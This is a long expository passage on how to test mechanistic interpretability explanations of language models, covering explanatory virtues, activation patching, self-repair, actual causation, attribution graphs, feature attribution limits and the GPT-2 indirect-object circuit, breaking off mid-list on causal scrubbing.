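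Let $E$ be an explanation, $B$ the background knowledge, and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ the observations. The first two virtues are the ingredients of Bayes' rule:

$$\text{Prior}(E) = P(E \mid B) \qquad \text{Accuracy}(E) = P(x \mid E)$$

Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation predicts the observations together than it predicts them one at a time:

$$\text{Co-explanation}(E) = \log \frac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

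Unification is the average of the same quantity over the observations that might have occurred, drawn from a set of possible data $\mathcal{X}$:

$$\text{Unification}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}}\left[\log \frac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}\right]$$

There are three measures of simplicity, and lower is better on each. Parsimony is the number of entities the explanation posits. Conciseness is its description length in bits, $|E|_B$, given the background knowledge. Complexity, $k(E)$, is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that parsimony is hard to measure because it is often unclear what counts as one entity. For example, the name-picking circuit has 26 entities if each head counts as one, but far fewer if each group of heads with the same role does.

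Suppose an explanation implies that ablating a head will harm performance on both of two sentences or on neither, with equal probability. Each harmful result then has a probability of 1/2, and so do the two together, whereas two independent results would have a joint probability of 1/4. If both ablations do harm, the co-explanation is $\log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/4} = 1$ bit. With only one observation, the numerator and denominator are the same, so co-explanation is always zero. Unification is also zero if the possible data consist of single observations.

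A single output can still provide several observations, because a researcher can intervene on the same run in several ways. An explanation of the output "Mary" might link the effect of removing pathway A to the effect of removing pathway B. It could then have some co-explanation, though only about that one run.

Under this formula, an explanation that correctly predicts every result with certainty, such as a law that covered every sentence perfectly, also scores zero for unification because all the probabilities are 1. A low score is therefore not always a fault.

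A single observation can show accuracy, and the explanation's simplicity does not depend on the data at all. But accuracy for one output is very easy to get. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider what they call the straightforward explanation, which is a complete record of every calculation the network performed on an input. It is causal and perfectly accurate, but it is hugely complex and predicts nothing new. The prior has to come from background knowledge, and two other virtues are hard to show with one case:

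- Fruitfulness is the probability the explanation gives to data that nobody had when they proposed it. It therefore requires new observations.
- An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it would lower $\log \text{Accuracy}(E) - k(E)$. One observation usually leaves room for many changes that fit just as well.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They rate circuits poorly on unification and co-explanation because researchers usually study each circuit on its own and give no special credit to explanations of related tasks that share components. Induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, are a promising exception because there is evidence that models reuse them for many tasks. This reuse is also a reason to give an induction head a higher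 prior than a head picked at random.

How simple an explanation is also depends on how many outputs it has to cover. Describing the 26-head circuit takes far more bits than writing down the single output "Mary". But the same description can cover 100,000 sentences, and it could easily be shorter than a list of all their outputs. A general mechanism can therefore be the best explanation of a single output, but only because it also explains other outputs.

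### Correlation and mechanism

Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether a causal claim needs more than one kind of evidence. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that it normally does. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson, 2019) restates their thesis that one normally has to establish both a correlation between the cause and the effect, after allowing for other factors, and the existence of a mechanism that accounts for it. One does not need to know the details of the mechanism.

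Williamson argues that correlations can arise in many ways. A sample may be too small, the study may measure the two groups differently, or a third factor may cause both things. Evidence of a mechanism, from sources as varied as laboratory experiments and autopsies, helps to rule these out. In Williamson's example, a large international study found a correlation between the heaviest mobile phone use and certain cancers, and another large study from Sweden confirmed it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the evidence for a mechanism to be weak, considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, and did not regard causation as established.

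Critics reply that doctors have often established causes before finding the mechanisms. Wilde (2024), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, reports several of their examples. Jeremy Howick cites soot as a cause of scrotal cancer and deep brain stimulation as a treatment for Parkinson's disease. Alex Broadbent and others cite smoking. Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded in 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer and suggested restrictions on it, when, according to these critics, nobody had established the mechanism. Donald Gillies therefore proposes a weaker thesis, in which the mechanism only needs to be plausible. Wilde finds the smoking example convincing but argues that weakening the thesis creates a problem for its defenders. They hold that causal claims explain by pointing to an actual mechanism, and a merely plausible one may not exist.

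The original argument is weaker in interpretability, because when a researcher patches one head and leaves the input and the rest of the network alone, no third factor can have caused both the patch and the change in output. But the change still does not show what the head does. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region stops the birds singing at once, because the sudden change disrupts other regions that depend on it, but permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary loss of song. Attention heads pose a similar problem because later components can partly compensate for a missing head, by amounts that vary with the input. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, therefore recommend combining the study of a model's internals with careful study of its behaviour, including unexpected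 behaviour in unusual cases.

Williamson is mainly concerned with general claims, but allows that the thesis may also cover single cases. A single event has no correlation of its own, so evidence of a correlation for one "Mary" has to come from other sentences, although the researcher can trace the mechanism in the run itself. With a class of models, researchers can usually measure the behaviour of many models easily, but they may have traced the mechanism in only one or two, and its presence in the rest is at best plausible. That would satisfy Gillies's version of the thesis but not the original.

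The word "normally" in the thesis also matters here, because Williamson exempts some cases in which the effect would have happened anyway. The network with two pathways that can each produce "Mary" may be one of them.

### Plausible to people or faithful to the model

The main objection to relying on prior plausibility is that people may favour the explanations they find convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to humans) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since anyone who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not need the explanation.

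They illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. The danger is greater for a judge who believes that a convincing explanation shows why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further, treating plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation rather than a property of the explanation.

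In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how easily a convincing pattern can mislead researchers. They took individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and looked at the ten sentences in a dataset that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the top sentences among questions from the website Quora asked about the meanings of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the neuron seemed to respond to historical events or opening dates. In sentences from novels, the top examples included people taking a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie out of somewhere.

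The annotators found patterns in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences, a likelihood ratio of about 6 in favour of the top sentences having something in common. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, so a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is more meaningful than a random direction. The samples were small (25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets), but 80% and 82% are so close that a modest error would not change this conclusion. Each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets occupying different regions of BERT's activation space, and to similar sentences lying close together within each region. They also found directions that carried a meaning within only one dataset. For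 example, "This neuron detects questions about songs" might be a fair description for Quora questions but false for English in general.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, produce even more fluent explanations than earlier methods. One copy of a model turns an activation into an English description, another turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for recovering the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. The descriptions read well because training starts from summaries written by Claude and penalises drift from that style, so their fluency is not evidence that they are true.

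Researchers can test a plausible explanation by intervening on the model. When Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it appeared to activate a "Texas" feature before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation could have failed this test, however natural it sounded.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching a direction in activation space can produce an effect through a pathway that is normally inactive. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied Makelov and colleagues' criterion to a tiny network that copies its input through one hidden unit. The unit failed the criterion, even though both sides accept it as the right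 explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the broader point that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results across tasks and models.

One reply to the objection is that a prior can rest on how often similar explanations have survived testing, rather than on what people find convincing. Such a record can contradict intuition. The 14.2% that Zhang and colleagues measured is a reason to doubt the name-picking circuit as an explanation of an error, however natural it seems. Refusing to use priors would not avoid the problem, since giving all 1,000 components the same chance is also an assumption.

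Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply differently, with their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. If it is true, researchers have some reason to look for intelligible explanations, but not to believe the first one they find. The conjecture also doesn't cover cases where a network has memorised an answer or relies on a collection of crude rules.

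Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring faithfulness by degrees rather than dismissing faithful explanation as hopeless. It could be measured for particular models and tasks, for regions of the input space, or even for single inputs. On this approach, a method's general record would supply the prior for whether its explanation of one output is trustworthy. Evidence about that output could justify trusting the explanation despite a poor record, and even a method with a good record could give a bad explanation.

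## Test an explanation of one output

A researcher tests an explanation of one output by rerunning the network on the same input with part of its computation changed. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend patching over ablation for most purposes, because patching can change one piece of information without changing the rest.

### Patching one sentence, step by step

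A language model first gives every possible next word piece a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the explanation is that a certain attention head made GPT-2 small prefer "Mary" to "John" in the Mary and John sentence. The quantity to watch is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". With made-up numbers, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save the value of every component. The difference is +3, so the model prefers "Mary".
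2. Run it on an altered sentence that ends "Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", and the difference is −3.
3. Run the altered sentence again, but give the head its saved value from the original sentence. The difference rises to −1.5.
4. Run the original sentence again, but give the head its value from the altered sentence. The difference falls to +2.4.

Step 3 restores the head and step 4 removes it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put restoration on a scale where 0 is the altered run and 1 is the original run:

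$$\text{share restored} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{altered}}}{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{altered}}} = \frac{-1.5 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = 0.25$$

Removing the head costs 0.6 of the same 6 points, or 0.1. The two figures differ because the rest of the network is in a different state in each run. Heimersheim and Nanda show how far apart they can be with two imaginary circuits, each containing components A and B:

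| How the circuit works | Restore only A in the altered run | Remove only A from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | No effect, because B still has its altered value | The answer is lost |
| Either A or B is enough | The answer returns | No effect, because B still works |

Restoration tests whether a component is sufficient and removal tests whether it is necessary, but both words have narrower meanings here than usual. In another of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer because its saved value already includes the head's effect. The neuron is sufficient in this test, but an explanation that mentioned only the neuron would leave out half of the mechanism.

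The altered sentence determines what the test can find. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals the components that track which leader the sentence is about. It does not reveal the components that make the answer a country, because a country completes both sentences. Likewise, the four steps above can help explain why the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but not why it predicted a name at all. Explaining that would require an altered sentence that a name does not complete.

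The score difference can also be misleading, because a patch that only damages the model may lower the score of "John" in the altered run, which looks like a partial return to "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's score as well.

### Choosing the replacement value

A researcher without a suitable altered sentence can replace the head's value with zero, with an average, or with its value on unrelated text. They can also add random noise to the numbers that represent the input's key words. These methods often give different results. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. When they added noise to the landmark's name, the peak effect of restoring certain middle layers was two to five times as large as when they swapped in another landmark. On the name-picking task in GPT-2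 small, adding noise and swapping names identified different sets of heads. With noise, one head that normally helps detect the repeated name seemed to harm performance.

They suspect that the noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text would not produce. Averages can cause the same problem. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint values of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, a combination the neurons never produce. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, reserves zero ablation for cases with no contrasting pair of texts, because zeros fall outside the normal range by construction.

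Zero ablation can even reverse a component's apparent effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) examined a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. On some inputs the head supported the right answer, yet setting its output to zero raised that answer's score. The model rescales its activations just before it computes the scores. Removing the head made the total activation smaller, so the rescaling amplified what remained.

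### Which further runs add evidence

Repeating a deterministic run adds no evidence, so a further run has to change something. Trying other replacement values is useful because the first result may have depended on a peculiarity of the value used. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a language model using values from 15 other prompts each time. On average the substitution reduced the layer's own contribution to about zero, but the effect varied substantially between values.

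If three replacement values lower the preference for "Mary" by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 points, the claim that the head supported "Mary" looks robust. If the results are instead a drop of 0.6, no change and a rise of 0.2, the researcher could say only that one particular substitution lowered the preference. Testing fifteen replacement values would give more comparisons for the same output, but it would not test the claim on other outputs.

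Slightly changed inputs can rule out rival explanations. If changing "store" to "station" makes the head's effect disappear, an explanation that mentions only the names is incomplete. Such inputs are evidence about the original output only if the model processes them the same way as the original input. The researcher can partly check this, for example by testing whether the head still attends to the name that occurs once.

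Measuring the output in several ways also helps. Heimersheim and Nanda regard agreement between measures as stronger evidence than any single measure. They trust the score difference most because components mostly add to scores. By contrast, adding 2 to a word piece's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

### The probability and the sampled word piece

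Many systems draw each word piece at random according to the model's probabilities. Patching explains why the model gave "Mary" a 50% chance, but whether "Mary" appears also depends on the draw.

Suppose the sampling program draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "Mary" if the number is below 0.5. Patching a head lowers the probability of "Mary" to 40%, so the number now has to be below 0.4. The patch changes the output if the program draws 0.45, but not if it draws 0.2. The head has the same effect on the probability in both cases, but it affects the output only in the first.

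If nobody recorded the draw, we know only that it was below 0.5, so there is a 0.1/0.5 = 20% chance that the patch would have changed the output. Drawing a fresh number for the patched run would not estimate this chance, because "Mary" would fail to appear 60% of the time with the patch but also 50% of the time without it.

The 20% also depends on how the program turns numbers into word pieces. After the patch, another program might assign "Mary" the numbers from 0.1 to 0.5. The probability would still be 40%, but a draw of 0.45 would give "Mary" and a draw of 0.05 would not. A full explanation of a sampled word piece must therefore include the sampling program and the recorded draw as well as the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest representing such noise as extra variables in the causal model. In longer outputs, each word piece becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed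 draw can alter everything after it.

### Whether a rerun answers the counterfactual question

Joshi and colleagues put claims about a single case on the top rung of Pearl's ladder and call them "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They say that guarantees about counterfactuals are exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice, and that it is an open problem to determine when patching a transformer gives the same answer as a true counterfactual.

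Others start from how much researchers know about a network. McGrath and colleagues observe that its causal model is known "with complete certainty", down to the individual parameters. In most causal research, the situation is almost the reverse. Mueller says counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks, but he thinks people often misinterpret them.

McGrath and colleagues seem to be right about claims that name a component and a replacement value. The hard step in an ordinary counterfactual is inferring the background conditions of the case, such as everything else about a patient that affected the illness. For a network, the background conditions are the input and any random draws, and the researcher can record both. Running the original sentence with the head set to the new value then gives exactly the output that the model would have produced, so no average over other prompts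 could be better evidence for the claim.

When researchers change a head and rerun the model, they can let later components respond or hold them at their original values. McGrath and colleagues call the result the total effect if the change spreads through the network, and the direct effect if everything else stays fixed. A head might have a direct effect of 2 points on the score difference but a total effect of only 0.6 because later heads compensate. Both numbers are correct, so the question "what if the head had been different?" is ambiguous until the researcher specifies what else stays fixed.

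Beckers (2022) argues in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that an explanation should also specify what must be left alone for it to hold. In a version of his example, a bank grants a loan if a person's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. The savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and qualifies for the loan. If the applicant is told that the income and deposit are enough, they might spend 20,000 of the savings and be refused. Similarly, the claim that restoring this head is enough for "Mary" depends on nobody interfering with the later components that carry the head's signal.

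A rerun also doesn't show that the model could ever be in the changed state. If the replacement value never occurs on real text, the rerun shows what the network computes from that value, but it may show little about what the head contributes in normal operation.

The hardest problem is choosing the variables. The weights provide an exact causal model, but its variables are numbers with no obvious meaning, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the right units of analysis remain unclear. One run can settle a claim about numbers, such as "setting this head to this value would have changed the output". A claim about a concept, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", is harder to test because someone has to show which change in the activations corresponds to recognising harm and nothing else. Showing this probably requires controlled supervision,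 in the form of examples in which the concept varies and other things stay the same.

Joshi and colleagues' example, the question of what change would have made a model refuse a harmful prompt, falls between these cases. One run is enough to verify that a proposed change makes the model refuse. But many changes might work, and finding one does not show that the model complied because that change was absent. Their pessimism is justified for claims about concepts, but too strong for claims that specify the component, the replacement value and what stays fixed.

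### Backup components and the hydra effect

Deciding what to hold fixed matters because language models often compensate for damage, so ablating an important component can make it look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over part of their function.

McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport someone plays. For each prompt, they measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's top answer, ablated one layer, and measured again. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late layers that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered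 it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda looked at single heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual prompts. In their terms, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word piece, but ablating the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found such repair across several model families and sizes. Possibly 30% of it came from the rescaling of activations just before the scores, which requires no backup component.

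The amount of repair varied greatly between predictions. Plots of 5,000 individual predictions for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M showed, for some heads, no clear relation between a head's direct contribution and the effect of ablating it. Sometimes the model did better without the head. A researcher therefore can't correct a single ablation result by assuming that the model repaired 70% of the damage, and has to measure the repair on that run by comparing the direct effect with the total effect.

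### Actual causes

Philosophers have long discussed cases with the same structure. Reyd and colleagues use a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it instead, yet we still say that Suzy's throw was the cause. This is called preemption, because one cause prevents another from operating. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, it is called overdetermination.

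Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the most influential definition of an actual cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the version that most of the recent work here uses. A set of variables with certain values is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The variables had those values and the outcome occurred.
- The outcome would not have occurred if the variables had had some other values while a chosen set of further variables, possibly empty, kept their actual values.
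- No smaller part of the set meets the other two conditions.

The permission to hold further variables at their actual values is what deals with backups. Let $N$ be 1 if a name mover supplies "Mary", let $B$ be 1 if a backup head does, and let $M$ be 1 if "Mary" beats "John". The backup works only when the name mover does not, and either is enough:

$$B = 1 - N, \qquad M = \max(N, B)$$

In the original run, $N = 1$, $B = 0$ and $M = 1$. Three runs then decide whether the name mover was an actual cause:

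| Run | Name mover | Backup | Does "Mary" win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Remove the name mover | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Remove the name mover and hold the backup at its original value | 0 | 0 | No |

Ablating the name mover alone did not change the output. The Halpern–Pearl definition still counts it as an actual cause, because "Mary" is no longer the top prediction when the name mover is ablated and the backup is held inactive, as it was in the original run. The backup can't have caused the output by supplying the name, because it didn't supply the name in that run. This agrees with the ordinary judgement about Suzy and Billy, and researchers can run the test on a real network by ablating one head while freezing the other. McGrath and colleagues suggested that actual causality might help to decide whether an output is due to the layer that normally produces it or to the components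 that compensate for its loss.

The definition is less intuitive when two components both produce "Mary" and either is enough, as in the earlier example of pathways A and B. The pair is then the cause, and each component is only part of it. Halpern notes that what people call a cause in everyday language is often part of a cause under this definition. Earlier versions of the definition would count each component as a cause. Two researchers using different versions could therefore agree on the result of every possible run and still disagree about whether head A caused "Mary". Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that one definition is right, and aims only to show that a definition is useful.

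Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had found such simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though backup components were well documented. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

Keeping a backup inactive while the name mover is off also puts the network in a state it would not reach by itself. Halpern (2008) argued in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that equations alone don't determine what caused what, and added a theory of which circumstances are normal. It is less clear what "normal" means inside a network, but values that occur on real text are better candidates than zeros.

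Searching for actual causes also takes a lot of computation. Each variable can be part of the proposed cause, held at its actual value, or left free to respond, so $n$ variables give about $3^n$ combinations, or about 2.5 trillion for the 26 heads of the name-picking circuit. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) avoids checking combinations one at a time by calculating limits on what the network can output across whole groups of them. On small networks, this method found every minimal cause among up to 28 yes-or-no input features within three minutes per case, and 68.7% of the cases had more than one minimal cause. Reyd and colleagues offer approximate algorithms that also handle models that involve randomness and variables with more than two values.

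### Attribution graphs

Patching requires the researcher to choose which components to test, but the attribution graphs developed by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic do not. To make one, the researchers first train a more readable substitute for part of the model. Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. The substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, is a network trained to reproduce the output of these blocks using features like those of a sparse autoencoder. Replacing the blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". The largest version they built for an 18-layer model had the same top prediction as the original only about half the time.

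To explain a particular prompt, the researchers adjust the replacement model so that it reproduces the original run exactly. They fix the attention patterns at their original values and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original block's. With attention fixed, each feature's direct influence on a later one is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. They draw these influences in a graph as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the output, and then remove the arrows that matter least.

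The error terms guarantee an exact match with the original output, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. They appear in the graph as unexplained points, and the more influence flows from them, the less the graph explains. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also leaves out why the model attended where it did. For the Mary and John sentence, it would omit how the circuit steers the name movers away from "John", which is a large part of the explanation.

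A chain of arrows also needs testing as a whole. Mueller warns that the last event in a chain may not counterfactually depend on the first, even when each event depends on the one before it. In his example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker wouldn't have ducked without the boulder and wouldn't have survived without ducking, but would have survived if there had been no boulder. He considers such failures likely in neural networks, where each component usually affects the output by many routes.

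For these reasons, the researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and check it by changing features in the original model, as in the "Texas" feature experiment. A successful check supports the parts of the graph that it tests. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of the mechanism. The quarter is their own judgement rather than an accuracy rate, but it suggests that a researcher who starts with a particular output often won't get a useful graph for it.

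Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the graphs to show which pairs of features lead a head to attend to a position. This addresses a gap in the earlier graphs, which treated attention patterns as fixed. The descriptions produced by the natural language autoencoders of 2026 are easier to read than the graphs, but they cover single activations and do not trace a path to the output.

### Scores for parts of the input

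The most widely used explanations of single predictions score each part of the input for its influence on the output, without examining the model's internals. LIME takes its scores from its local linear model. SHAP adds the parts of the input one at a time, in every possible order, and scores each part by the average change it causes in the output. SHAP's scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline.

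SHAP scores don't always show whether removing a feature would change the output. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two features is present and 0 otherwise, and both are present. Whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1/2 when averaged over the two orders. Now suppose a second model outputs 1 only if both features are present. The feature added last raises the output from 0 to 1, so each again scores 1/2. But removing one feature would change only the second model's output.

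*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a much more general result. It covers methods that are complete, meaning the scores add up as SHAP's do, and linear, meaning the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For reasonably flexible kinds of models, including neural networks, using such scores to infer how the output would respond to changes in a feature may be no better than guessing. The true positive rate plus the true negative rate of these inferences can be at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem applies to SHAP and to integrated gradients, another popular method, but not to LIME, which is not complete in general.

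Despite the theorem, the scores still correctly describe how a certain formula divides up one prediction, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions of what the model would do on a changed input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the question and then running the model on suitably changed inputs, which can work better than more complicated methods.

Work on causal explanation suggests further limits. Beckers classes the scores as measures of association, which he considers suitable for understanding a model but not for advising people what to do. For example, a model might have learned that everyone with a safety deposit box gets a loan, but renting one would not help an applicant whose savings were too low. Reyd and colleagues cite Tim Miller's argument that a list of weighted contributions is not yet an explanation, because an explanation should pick out a few causes and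 show why one outcome occurred rather than another.

Changing the inputs directly also requires care, because some changes are impossible in reality. Strobel and colleagues examined a model of decisions about the US food assistance programme SNAP, in which some facts about a household determine others. When they treated the inputs as independent, the median number of causes they found more than doubled, and 14.9% of those causes were spurious. The 14.9% figure assumes that their account of how the facts depend on one another is correct.

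## Test an explanation of a behaviour across many inputs

An explanation of a behaviour applies to inputs that nobody has tried, so a researcher has to test it on a sample and work out how far the results extend. Researchers have been testing the circuit for the Mary and John task since 2022 and have encountered most of the difficulties with this kind of evidence.

### How researchers found the Mary and John circuit

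Wang and colleagues started at the output of GPT-2 small and worked backwards. They used path patching, a version of activation patching in which a head's replacement value reaches only a chosen destination, without passing through other heads on the way. They took the replacement values from versions of each sentence with three random names, and averaged the effects over many sentences.

Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the final scores. Three heads, the name movers, raised the score of the unrepeated name relative to the repeated one. On average, 59% of their attention went to the unrepeated name. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring word pieces more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.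 Two other heads, the "negative name movers", lowered the score of the name they attended to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty for mistakes during training.

They then looked for what steers the name movers towards "Mary" and found four heads, which they called S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, here "John"). When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The four heads send two signals, the name to avoid and the position to avoid, and the position has the larger effect.

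The position comes from earlier heads. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first. Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", which previous token heads have marked as following "John". Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated patterns, but here they supply a pointer to a position.

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, and the gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5%. Eight backup name movers had taken over, and including them brought the circuit to 26 heads in seven groups. The circuit leaves out the MLP blocks. Ablating any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task, so the heads cannot be the whole mechanism.

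### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average score for the right name minus its score for the repeated name, and let $F(C)$ be the same average when only the circuit $C$ is running and everything else has its average value. The circuit is faithful if this gap is small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The full model's average was 3.56, and the circuit fell short by 0.46, or 13%. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, so it looked more faithful even though it lacks ten heads that affect the task at least sometimes. You can't find missing components by measuring faithfulness if the remaining ones are enough on their own, as in the earlier example of pathways A and B.

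The completeness test addresses this. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit should have about the same result as removing it from the full model:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If the explanation mentions only pathway A, removing A leaves nothing of the explanation, but the model still works. About 67 million sets can be formed from the 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues could check only some of them. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what the sets had in common.

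The minimality test is for unnecessary heads. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ makes a difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is needed because a backup head matters only when the name movers are missing. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original score difference. The test is easy to pass, since the researcher can choose $K$ to make the head look important.

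A circuit can pass the minimality test and still be larger than it needs to be. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which one component carries the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing either of those two alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a smaller circuit that works. The strictest of the paper's four definitions of minimality therefore requires that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

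### How the choice of measure changes faithfulness

Wang and colleagues averaged the scores before comparing them, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If a circuit's score difference were 2 points higher than the model's on half the sentences and 2 points lower on the rest, the circuit would appear perfectly faithful. Averaging the size of the error on each sentence avoids this problem.

The score also depends on which connections the researcher leaves in place. Many automated searches select individual connections between components. A researcher can keep only those, or every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared the two options in five models from the Pythia family. In the largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, the second, more permissive option raised the accuracy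 of one set of connections by 85 percentage points. They report that most circuit studies use this option.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on the values used to replace activations outside it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used values from altered inputs, their circuits in the four larger models had average accuracies between 88% and 96%. When they used zeros, accuracy in those models fell almost to chance. A statement such as "the circuit is 90% faithful" is therefore incomplete without the replacement value, the connections kept and the way the errors were averaged.

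Later work has also found limits to what the Mary and John circuit explains. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that the circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. They also cite 2026 work by Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families, with different circuits for different sentence templates. A name mover could keep its general role while the signals inside it changed completely between templates. Together with the circuit's failure to reproduce most of the model's errors, these findings suggest that the circuit describes correct answers on familiar templates much better than it describes the whole behaviour.

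### Causal scrubbing

A faithful circuit contains components that are enough for the task, but the explanation may still be wrong about what each component does. Causal scrubbing, an algorithm that Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests these roles. If a component really carries only one piece of information, its value on any other input that agrees on that information should work just as well. The algorithm makes all such swaps at once:

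1. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of the components that matter, the information each one carries, and which components feed which.
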